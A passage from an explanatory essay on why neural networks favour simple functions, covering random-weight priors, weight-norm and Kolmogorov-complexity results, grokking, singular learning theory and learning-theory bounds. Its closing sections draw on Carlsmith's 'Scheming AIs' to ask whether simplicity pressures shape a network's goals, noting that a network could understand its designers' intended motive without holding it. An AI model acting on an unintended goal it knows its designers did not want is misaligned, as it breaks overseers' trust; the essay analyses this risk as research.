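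Each network then learned the answers to 64 of the 128 inputs and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random would get half the new answers wrong on average. Both networks did better than this when the correct function was simple, but the σ = 8 network made significantly more errors than the σ = 1 network. For very complicated functions, both did badly and the σ = 1 network lost its advantage.

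The difference between the networks remained after training. The σ = 1 network usually learned a function simpler than the correct one, while the σ = 8 network usually learned a more complicated one. In one experiment with 100 training inputs, every solution found in 10,000 runs had a complexity of at most about 70 at σ = 1 and at least about 70 at σ = 8.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues could also predict how complicated the learned functions would be. A function that gives the wrong answer to a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. If ε is 10% and m is 64, this is about 1 in 850. They multiplied these probabilities by the prior for each level of complexity and compared the result with the functions that trained networks learned. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the predictions differed from the results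 by about 0.3 on average, while the results for the two networks differed from each other by 2.26. So a calculation that used only random weights and the training data predicted most of what gradient descent did here.

Results for images were similar but less exact. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, test error rose as the researchers increased σ or added layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. Lempel-Ziv complexity isn't practical for images, so the researchers used a rough substitute, the share of images for which a small change can alter the network's answer. By this measure, random networks with a larger σ produced more complicated functions. The advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank when the researchers gave a quarter or half of the training digits random labels, which makes the correct function more complicated.

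A larger σ may also change things other than the prior, including how training proceeds. Networks with a different activation function, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, provide a partial check. If the units have no constant terms, making every weight eight times larger makes the output larger but never changes its sign, so the function stays the same and the bias towards simple functions hardly depends on σ. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that σ also had little effect on how well ReLU networks predicted when they used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. This supports their explanation. With a squared-error loss, however, a large σ made ReLU networks predict badly too, even though their prior had not changed. The simplicity of the prior therefore isn't the only thing that matters, and the size of the weights seems to have its own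 effect.

### Is the theoretical bound trivial?

Valle Pérez and colleagues didn't just happen to find the bias. They expected it because of a bound that resembles Leonid Levin's 1974 result about random programs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. When a is 1 and b is small, P(f) is at most about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᶠ⁾.

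The reasoning behind bounds of this kind is fairly short:

1. A program of some length c can describe the network's design and the distribution of its random weights.
2. These determine the probability of every function, and so define a code in which f takes about −log₂ P(f) bits.
3. We can therefore describe f in about c − log₂ P(f) bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity can't be greater than that.
4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

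Carlsmith, who had not studied the result in depth, worries in a footnote that it is close to vacuous. The argument works for any distribution over parameters, so we don't seem to learn much from it about any particular one. If a function counts as simple only because the distribution makes it easy to encode, this is another case of trivial simplicity.

The objection is right that the bound doesn't predict a bias. Suppose every function of seven inputs had the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸. We can describe any of them by listing its 128 answers, so K is never much above 128 and the bound holds, even though there is no preference for simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument proves only that any bias will follow the bound, not that a bias exists.

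The bound still rules some things out when c is small. We could invent a distribution that made one random-looking function very common, but its description would have to include that function, which would make c large. Real networks have short descriptions, so c is small and no single complicated function can be common. But complicated functions can be common as a group, as they were at σ = 8.

The measurements don't have this problem. Lempel-Ziv complexity was decades old when researchers applied it to these networks, and its definition doesn't depend on weights or their distribution, so the common functions could have turned out to be complicated. The result did change when σ changed, although the same theoretical argument applies to both networks. Carlsmith finds these results "more substantive and interesting" than the bound.

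These complexity measures still depend on a choice of language, because listing the 128 inputs in a scrambled order would change the Lempel-Ziv complexity of many functions. This doesn't seem a serious problem here, because numerical order is a natural choice and the length of the shortest logical formula doesn't depend on input order.

### Which parts of the design matter?

The σ = 8 results show that a neural network doesn't automatically have a useful simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Neural redshift* (2024), also by examining networks with random weights. Pakman and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that most weight settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Teney and colleagues trace the bias towards low complexity to the network's architecture, especially ReLU. Networks with other components can be biased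 towards more complicated functions.

In *Do we always need the simplicity bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues found that the bias suits some data better than others. ReLU's bias towards simple functions works well for images, but for tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of patients' test results, activation functions that favour more complicated functions can do better. This fits the results of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, whose strongly biased network had an advantage only when the correct function was fairly simple.

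Mingard, Rees and colleagues could easily weaken the simplicity bias but could not make it much stronger, so there may be a practical limit to its strength. They also warn that a network with too strong a bias would have trouble finding complicated functions when the data require them.

### Transformers and language models

There is less direct evidence about transformers, the architecture that language models use. Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bhattamishra and colleagues, who measured how often changing one input changes a function's output. Transformers with random weights tended to produce functions with low sensitivity to such changes, which are usually simple by other measures too. But these functions again had only a few inputs, each 0 or 1.

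*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on tasks at several levels of complexity, where the more flexible kinds of rule could also fit data from the simpler ones, much as a parabola can fit points on a line. Given examples in a prompt, the trained transformers consistently used the simplest kind of rule that could fit them. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to apply Occam's razor to its prompt, but only indirect evidence about claim (a), which concerns the solutions that training selects. The transformers had seen both simple and complicated tasks during training, so they could have learned the preference from the data.

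The most exact measurements come from networks with seven inputs, where researchers can use Lempel-Ziv complexity and list the network's answer to every possible input. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also trained networks on functions of 128 inputs, using up to 16,384 examples. Networks with σ = 1 or 2 could learn to copy the first input, but none could learn a random function. For images, the evidence depends on the rough substitute for complexity, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues know of no study that checks whether different complexity measures agree for images as they do for small functions.

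The same experiment is impossible for a language model. With a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 words and parts of words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts only ten items long, so nobody could list the model's answers to all of them. Researchers would have to choose a sample of prompts and a measure of complexity for the replies, and the results might depend heavily on both choices.

Fine-tuning a language model also starts from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the functions that are easy to reach from there may be quite different from those that random weights tend to produce. In the experiments with cheese preferences and shipping routes, for instance, what a model learned from the same fine-tuning examples depended on the documents it had been trained on before. Mingard, Rees and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4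 comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Their results are strong evidence that small networks trained from scratch favour simple functions, but applying them to fine-tuning a language model is an extrapolation.

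## What does training keep small inside the network?

In some of Mingard, Rees and colleagues' experiments, networks with larger weights made worse predictions even though the prior over functions hadn't changed. Most training procedures keep weights small through weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.999, after each step of gradient descent. At that rate, a weight that doesn't help reduce the loss halves about every 693 steps, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps enlarging it.

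The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay favours solutions with a small norm among those that fit the data equally well.

Suppose again that a network computes w₁c + w₂s, where colour c is ±3, shape s is ±1 and the correct output is ±1. The pure colour rule has weights of 1/3 and 0, so its squared norm is 0.11. The pure shape rule has weights of 0 and 1, so its squared norm is 1. The smallest squared norm that still gives the correct output is 0.10, from a mixture with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Gradient descent finds this mixture when it starts from zero. But if colour were ±1 and shape ±3, the shape rule would have a smaller norm than the colour rule. So the norm depends on how we represent the inputs, much as description length depends on the choice of language.

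### From small weights to short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that small weights and short programs are closely related in looped transformers. These networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can in principle run any program. Musat also assumes constant precision, meaning that every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a maximum size.

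Measure the squared norm in units of δ², so that each non-zero weight adds at least 1. The theorem is that the smallest squared norm of any such network that computes a function f is approximately

K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If K(f) is a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000.

In the first half of the proof, Musat shows that a network with few non-zero weights has a short description. If the network has N non-zero weights, we can delete every unit whose incoming weights are all zero, which leaves at most about N units. Stating where a non-zero weight goes then takes about log₂ N bits, and stating its value takes a few more. A program of roughly N log₂ N bits can therefore list the whole network and include the fixed code that runs it. K(f) is at most the length of this program, so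 N can't be much smaller than K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Musat then shows that a network this small exists, by storing the shortest program for f in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights with 1,000 non-zero entries has about 2¹¹⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the pattern can store about 11,400 bits, or about 11 bits per non-zero weight, even if all the non-zero weights have the same value. A circuit reads the grid entry by entry, and the looped transformer runs the stored program. For very long programs, the reading circuit adds a negligible amount to the norm.

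It follows that the best possible result of training with weight decay compresses the data about as well as the best hypothesis under the universal prior, provided that the strength of the decay suits the complexity of the task. This is a striking result, but there are several reasons why it may not tell us which solution a real network learns:

- It is asymptotic. When K is a million bits, an error of 1% is 10,000 bits, and the difference between the intended solution and a rival could easily be smaller than that.
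- It concerns the global optimum, the best of all possible weight settings. Gradient descent may not find it.
- It needs a loop. Without one, a short program that runs for a long time may have no small network. Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the norm of a network without loops to the size of a binary circuit, which depends on runtime as well as program length.

Musat also doubts that ordinary priors over weights reproduce the universal prior over functions. Suppose we draw the weights of larger and larger looped networks independently at random. Networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, and almost no network ever outputs anything if that number stays finite. Musat calls this investigation preliminary, but it means that a theorem about the smallest network for each function doesn't tell us how often random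 weights produce that function.

### Grokking

The best-studied example of weight decay changing what a network has learned is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 is 11 past a full turn. Researchers train a network on some of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and test it on the rest.

The network soon answers all the training questions correctly but does badly on the questions held out for testing. Much later, its test accuracy rises abruptly without any new examples. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 and found that weight decay was essential in their experiments.

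At first the network memorises the training answers. Later it uses a method that Nanda and colleagues identified in 2023. The network places each number on a circle, so that 40 becomes 40/59 of a full turn, and adds two numbers by adding their turns. A sum that goes past a full turn wraps round to the right place. The network uses several circles at once, with a different spacing between successive numbers on each. The parts of the network that do this are called Fourier circuits, after the mathematics of waves.

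*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) summarises an explanation by Varma and colleagues. The network scores each possible answer, and low loss requires a high score for the right one. The Fourier circuit produces larger scores than memorisation does for the same weight norm, so under weight decay it eventually replaces memorisation. This makes sense because a memorised table needs an entry for every training question, while the same Fourier circuit works for all of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides the process into three stages, one of memorisation and two of generalisation, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the learned features into a few Fourier components.

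Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the norm controls the change. In their network for 59 numbers, the norm rose during memorisation and then fell under weight decay. Test accuracy reached 90% when the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% of the questions or 65%. However, the network didn't need to reach that range to generalise. When they held the norm at a fixed value throughout training, the network still generalised at values above the range, but took longer. Across four sizes of task, a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time.

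*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained without weight decay grokked modular addition and subtraction while their weight norm rose continuously. So weight decay can replace memorisation with an algorithm that needs smaller weights, but grokking doesn't require the norm to shrink. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several other proposed explanations for grokking, including a late change from using fixed features to learning new ones.

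Some other kind of complexity may fall even when the norm doesn't. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* argues that simpler proxies can mislead, and instead approximates the network's Kolmogorov complexity. This complexity rises as the network memorises and falls as it generalises.

Even so, grokking experiments compare a memorised table of answers with a general rule, and their test questions come from the same source as the training questions. They don't show which of two general rules training would favour.

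### How much room a solution has

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures a solution's complexity by the volume of the low-loss region around it in parameter space, rather than by the size of its weights. This region contains all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the region's volume usually shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power of λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. The table gives λ for three simple cases with two weights, where w₁ and w₂ are distances from the solution.

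| Extra loss | λ | Effect on volume of making ε 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 100 times smaller |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 | 10 times smaller |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | 1/4 | about 3 times smaller |

A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. In the first two cases λ is half the number of weights that matter, so people often call 2λ an effective number of parameters. But the third case also has one weight that matters, and its λ is only 1/4, because small changes to that weight do less harm.

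A Bayesian learner prefers regions of parameter space with low free energy, which is approximately

n × loss + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples and the loss is the average per example. The formula has a fairly simple explanation. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the solution's has fallen behind by more than 1 nat in total. (A nat is the unit of log loss when we use natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The region's weight in the posterior therefore depends on the volume of settings within 1/n of the solution, which is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Taking minus the logarithm of this gives λ log n. If λ is half the number of parameters, this is the penalty in the Bayesian Information Criterion.

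With a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so a solution whose λ is lower by 10 has an advantage of about 138 nats. This is cancelled if the other solution's loss is lower by just 0.00014 nats per example. With a billion examples the advantage grows to 207 nats, but a difference in loss of only 0.0000002 nats per example cancels it. If both solutions fit the data equally well, as the colour and shape rules do, the solution with the lower λ keeps its full advantage, and 138 nats means odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1 in its favour.

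These figures leave out terms that don't grow with n, or grow only very slowly. One of them reflects how much of the parameter space the region takes up to begin with. In a network with billions of weights, that term could easily differ by more than 138 nats between two solutions, so we might not be able to tell from λ alone which is more probable.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to modular addition in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, from 100 random starts, and estimated λ from the training data alone. After the networks had memorised the training set, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on new questions increased sharply. We would expect this if training moves from a complicated solution to a simpler one.

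Their formulas support this less clearly than their measurements do. For a network of this size, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising one, which is the wrong order. The two values aren't really comparable, because the calculation for the first assumes that half the network is frozen. Cullen and colleagues also note that λ is lower if the solution effectively uses fewer hidden units. They acknowledge that the theory describes which region a Bayesian learner would favour, and that its connection with gradient descent is incomplete.

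### Compressing language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues connect λ with minimum description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They prove that there is a two-part code, describing one setting of the network's parameters and then the data, that is only about λ log n longer than a code based on the true source of the data.

1. They make a finite list of possible predictors, so that every predictor the network can represent is within ε of one on the list.
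2. They give shorter codes to predictors that take up more of the parameter space. A predictor with a share V of the volume gets a code of length −log V.
3. With n examples, the best choice of ε is proportional to 1/n. A finer list would draw distinctions that the data can't support.
4. The volume is then roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the description has a length of about λ log n.

The second step makes a predictor's description short because its volume is large, so the theorem on its own comes close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. The experiments are a more independent test because they use quantization, an ordinary compression method that rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. With 16 values, for example, each weight takes 4 bits. A solution with more room around it should survive coarser rounding, and by a rough argument the bits needed per weight should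 rise in proportion to λ.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters and saved at many points in training. For each saved model, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word). Over a large part of training, the number of bits rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

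This is good evidence that estimates of λ measure something real in large models. But both λ and the number of bits rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together over time will be correlated. The straight lines also leave out some of the saved models. The tolerance of 0.5 nats is fairly large too, since it allows the probability of the correct token to fall by about 40% on average. Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates of λ are sensitive to technical settings and probably differ from the true values.

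The rise in λ also shows that training doesn't simply make a network less complex. A language model has a lot to learn, and training favours extra complexity if it lowers the loss enough. The preference for a low λ matters most when two solutions have almost the same loss.

### Why a short program may not have a large volume

A solution that takes up a large volume corresponds to a short code in one sense. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider a program that contains a description of a network, draws its weights at random and generates data from the network. The universal prior includes this program, so by the regret bound the data's code length under that prior is at most the free energy plus a constant that accounts for the network's description.

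The bound works in only one direction, because a short program for the data may have no large region in the network's parameter space. In Musat's construction, the 1,000-by-1,000 grid stores a program of about 11,400 bits, and its squared norm is only 1,000. But all million entries, including the 999,000 zeros, have to stay near the right values. If each entry could vary over half its allowed range without breaking the program, the solution would take up 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the grid's possible settings. Its complexity measured by volume would then be a million bits, even though the network is simple by norm.

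Bushnaq (2025) runs into a similar problem in *From SLT to AIT*. Bushnaq conjectures that a universal machine with enough time and memory can predict nearly as well as any given network, because it can simulate the network. Bushnaq thinks the converse, that a Bayesian network can predict nearly as well as any short, fast program, is probably false for arbitrary network designs. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, since they can simulate a computer. Bushnaq has not managed to prove this, because it is hard to ensure that the unused weights don't interfere with the calculation, whatever their values.

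A longer program can even have a larger volume than a shorter one if it is more robust. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study programs that sometimes misread their own code. Suppose a program misreads one symbol with probability e, and that the misreading makes its answer wrong. In their set-up, the loss then grows roughly as e². A longer program could do the calculation three times and take a majority vote. Its answer is wrong only if at least two attempts fail, which has a probability of about 3e², so its loss grows roughly as 9e⁴.

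If we tolerate a loss of 0.0001, e can be as high as 0.01 for the short program and almost 0.06 for the longer one. The symbol adds 1/2 to λ in the short program but only 1/4 in the longer one. The code for the vote also adds to λ, so the longer program doesn't always have the lower λ, but it can, even though it is slower. Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm to another even if both always give the same answers.

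Bushnaq also uses volume to bound the loss on new kinds of input, which the free-energy formula can't do because it applies only when all the examples come from one source. This volume is the share of parameter space that gives nearly the same probabilities as a chosen solution on every possible input. If the share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the solution has a description length of 1,000 bits. A Bayesian network's total log loss then exceeds that solution's by at most 1,000 bits plus a small allowance for each prediction, even if the source of the inputs changes.

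But the bound assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels after the change. Each time the learner gives the right answer a probability of only 1%, it adds about 6.6 bits of loss, so a limit of 1,000 bits permits about 150 confident mistakes. A network could follow the colour rule for that many swapped items without violating the bound, so the bound offers little reassurance if one mistake could be a disaster.

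These results about volume all concern Bayesian learners, which can weigh every region of parameter space, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps from its starting point. In *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, an online discussion with Bushnaq, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that networks tend to learn the most efficient solution they can reach by modifying an earlier one. The standard example of a short rule that is hard to reach this way is parity, where the task is to say whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1, without knowing which inputs count. Anyone who knows some algebra can work out the right inputs from a modest number of examples. But on random inputs, a guess that includes all the right inputs except one does no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is getting closer.

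## Does Occam's razor explain why the preference works, and does it extend to goals?

Small networks trained from scratch tend to learn simple functions, and trained networks usually predict new examples well. Many researchers use Occam's razor to connect these facts, saying that networks predict well because they tend to learn simple rules, and simple rules are more likely to be right. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue that this explanation has a gap. An older theory proved a connection between simplicity and good predictions, but it used a different kind of simplicity.

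### Simple classes of rules

The older theory, statistical learning theory, starts from a learner's model class, which is the set of all rules the learner could return. The generalisation gap is the difference between a rule's error rate on the training examples and its error rate on new examples from the same source.

Suppose a rule is wrong about 10% of all items. The chance that it gets 100 random training examples right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the class contains 100 rules this bad, the chance that any of them looks perfect is at most about 1 in 380. If it contains ten million, we should expect a few hundred to look perfect, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a rule is good.

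Many classes are infinite, so we can't just count their rules. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains the usual alternative for rules with two possible labels. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some rule in the class gives those labels. The capacity of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways, provided the points aren't in a row. They can't do this for any set of four points, so the capacity of this class is 3. If the four points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates two opposite corners from the other two.

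The theory's central theorem is that a class is guaranteed to have small generalisation gaps, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if its capacity is finite. The guarantee gets stronger as the capacity gets lower.

Low capacity is a kind of simplicity, but it is a property of the class of rules, not of the individual rules. In the calculation above, a hundred long, convoluted rules would give the same protection as a hundred short ones.

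A class with few parameters can also have a high capacity. For example, the rules that label a point x positive if sin(πax) is above zero, and negative otherwise, have only one adjustable parameter, a, but their capacity is infinite. On the points 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each label depends on a different binary digit of a, with 1 giving a negative label and 0 a positive one. If a is 5.5, which is 101.1 in binary, the first three labels are negative, positive and negative. We can produce any other pattern by choosing the digits of a, so the class can shatter a set of any size. If we only counted parameters, we would judge this class to be no more flexible than y = ax.

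A learner can also use a series of classes of increasing capacity, and choose the rule that minimises training error plus a penalty for the capacity of the rule's class. Sterkenburg (2026), in the sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that this justifies trading some accuracy on the training data for simplicity, without assuming that the truth is simple. If a simple class contains no good rule, the learner will probably notice, because the gap between training error and error on new data is small, so the training error will be high too. So this version of the razor doesn't depend on claim (c), that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

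### Learning random labels

The capacity of a modern network is so high that the theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful. The main evidence is the random-label experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without two regularisers, which are techniques meant to prevent overfitting. One was weight decay and the other was random cropping of the photographs. For a network with about 1.65 million weights, the results were:

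| Labels | Regularisers | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | both | 100% | 89.05% |
| Correct | neither | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | neither | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs with 3,072 values each, so 103,072 weights would be enough, far fewer than the network in the table has.

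The networks made almost no mistakes on the random labels during training. They should have made many if training could reach only a small, low-capacity part of this enormous class, so we can't defend the classical explanation that way. The regularisers don't support it either, since removing both lowered accuracy on new photographs by only 3.3 percentage points.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which gives only a very weak guarantee for a class with very high capacity. A learner that uses such a class can still do well, particularly if the examples come from a favourable source, but the theorem doesn't explain why these networks do well.

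### Simple rules in a complicated class

Newer explanations start from the fact that many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, so something else must determine which one is learned. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) suggest in *Deep learning* that the training algorithm does. In the cases they can analyse, the learned function is the sum of a simple part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and does little harm to predictions. Other researchers propose that training selects the smoothest function that fits, or the one with the smallest weights or the shortest description.

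These are all properties of individual rules. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn know of no theorem that connects any of them to good predictions in the way the classical theorem does for capacity. They doubt that one exists, because an individual rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. They think that calling the preference "Occam's razor" presents a substantive assumption about which rules are good as a familiar principle of method.

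Wilson thinks that long-standing theory already explains the networks' success. The simplest version gives each rule a prior, P, before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. The proof is short:

1. For a single rule chosen in advance, the chance that its error on new examples exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
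2. Give each rule its own margin t, chosen so that this chance equals P × δ. Rules with a higher prior get a smaller margin.
3. The priors add up to at most 1, so the chance that any rule exceeds its margin is at most δ.
4. Solving e^(−2nt²) = Pδ for t gives the square root in the formula.

If the prior halves with each bit of description length, then with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule of 1,000 bits has a margin of 8.3 percentage points, and a rule of 10,000 bits has a margin of 26 points. To reproduce 50,000 random labels in ten classes, a network almost certainly needs about 166,000 bits, which gives a margin of over 100 points and so no guarantee. Description length, unlike capacity, therefore distinguishes a network that has learned something from one that has memorised noise. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type to show, with at least 95% confidence,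 that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn reply that such bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Whether they are depends on the data, not on the theorem. This seems right, although Wilson's bound is more useful than their criticism might suggest. If someone trains a network and finds that it is both accurate and compressible, the bound supports trusting it on new examples of the same kind. But step 3 works for any prior. If we fixed a code in which some convoluted rules were short, and one of them fitted the data, it would have the same guarantee. So the bound applies to any rule that fits the data and has a high prior that we chose in advance, and it doesn't explain why rules that are simple in ordinary languages so often fit.

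Wilson also responds to the worry about language, arguing that a program that translates one language into another takes up kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of training data. This is a good answer for the size of the margin when n is large. An extra 8,000 bits could increase the margin by up to about 24 points with 50,000 examples, but by less than one point with 50 million. The answer doesn't help us predict which of two perfectly fitting rules a network will learn, because both rules would also fit more data of the same kind.

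### No free lunch

The bias can't be good for every possible problem. Suppose a learner has to label two new items as 0 or 1, and all four pairs of labels are equally likely whatever the training data were. If it guesses 0 for both, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the fourth, an average of 50%. Every other guess has the same average. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this to all learners and any number of new items. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that we have no a priori basis for preferring one learner's hypothesis to another's.

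Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems don't resemble a random draw from all possible ones. They prove that when labels are incompressible, as almost all random labellings are, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough set of them. To show that real labels are different, they used trained networks as compressors. Describing the network and correcting its predictions often took far fewer bits than listing the labels directly.

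Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, and a bound like Wilson's accounted for most of their accuracy. They conclude that data from very different fields are biased towards low complexity, and that neural networks share this bias.

This is good evidence that a simplicity bias suits many of the problems people give to networks. It also confirms that the explanation depends on a fact about the data. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to classical theory too, since someone has to choose a class of rules that contains a good one. But classical theory's guarantee of a small gap between training and test error holds even if the class contains no good rule, whereas the newer explanation fails if the simple rules are bad.

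### Why would the simple rules be good ones?

The preference for simplicity may work because the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn consider this too strong an assumption to base the explanation on. They add that we can't use the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple and then use that simplicity to explain the success.

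People may also make the data simple. They chose CIFAR-10's ten categories and collected photographs that fit them, whereas photographs taken at random would be much messier. This can't be the whole explanation, because language models learn from text that nobody wrote or arranged to train them.

The more modest answer is that simplicity helps in some fields for reasons specific to those fields, much as Sober holds for parsimony in science. Batterman and Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have distinctive statistical patterns, which deep networks are well suited to finding. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn don't endorse any of these answers, but they describe this one as a retreat from a general principle. Still, this answer fits the experiments best, since Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that their networks' strong simplicity bias helped only when the correct function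 was fairly simple. Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that the relevant patterns may nonetheless be very widespread.

### New kinds of input

These guarantees all assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Sterkenburg notes that if the source changes, even the definition of a rule's true error rate is in doubt, because that rate is an average over examples from the source.

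Suppose the designers want to sort by shape, and one in a million items from the training source has its colour swapped. The colour rule has a true error rate of one in a million, so it can satisfy every bound in this section and would get a perfect score on almost any ordinary test. If the model is later used where all the colours are swapped, the colour rule will be wrong every time. The shape rule satisfies the same bounds, so they give no reason to expect one rule rather than the other.

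For factual questions, a simple rule might still be more likely to be right on new kinds of input. Newton's law of gravity is simple, and it applies to moons as well as apples. Someone who thinks nature often works like this has reason to expect simple theories to hold outside the conditions in which scientists tested them. But that reason is claim (c), not a theorem of learning theory.

### Goals have no truth to track

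Even claim (c) doesn't obviously apply to goals. In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers the idea that training favours simple solutions because real-world patterns tend to be simple. This could explain why a network's beliefs are simple, since simple beliefs are then more likely to be accurate and to reduce the loss. But unless some form of moral realism (roughly, the view that there are objective facts about what is good) is correct, there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to approximate. Carlsmith compares a training process that favoured simple goals to a person who denies that there are moral facts but prefers a simple morality anyway, because simple theories in other subjects tend to be true.

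In the shipping experiment, for example, no fact about ships or trade makes following the charter truer than maximising profit. Acting on either motive meant recommending the same ship in every ordinary training example, so both fit the data equally well.

There is a fact about which motive the designers intended, and a network could use something like Occam's razor to work it out. But the result would be a belief about the designers, which wouldn't by itself give the network that motive. A con artist may understand exactly what the victim wants without wanting it too. Moral realism faces a similar difficulty, because even if there are moral facts and they are simple, a network could represent them accurately without acting on them. Many intended goals, such as following a shipping company's charter, aren't moral truths in any case.

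Occam's razor is advice to an inquirer about what to believe. The goal a network ends up with depends on causes such as its design, starting weights, training data and training algorithm. So the success of simple theories in science is no reason to expect a network to acquire either the goal its designers intended or a simpler, unintended one.

Training may still favour simple goals for reasons unrelated to truth. Weight decay shrinks weights that help represent goals by the same proportion as weights that help represent facts. Carlsmith's preferred argument for a simplicity bias, that a solution using fewer parameters leaves more free for other tasks, also applies to both. If such pressures are strong enough, claim (a) could be true of goals even though the usual reason for welcoming a simplicity bias doesn't apply to them.

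## When the simplest rule is not the intended one, which does a network learn?

Shortcut learning happens when a learner does well in training by using a rule that its designers didn't intend. Animals do it too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that rats found their way through a maze by using the smell of the paint to tell the colours of its walls apart. Researchers had thought the rats were seeing subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have very poor colour vision.

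If a shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, a simplicity bias favours the shortcut. But training also favours rules that fit the data well, and many shortcuts get some training examples wrong. So the rule a network learns should depend on how much simpler the shortcut is, how often it fails and how many examples there are.

### How much data does the better rule need?

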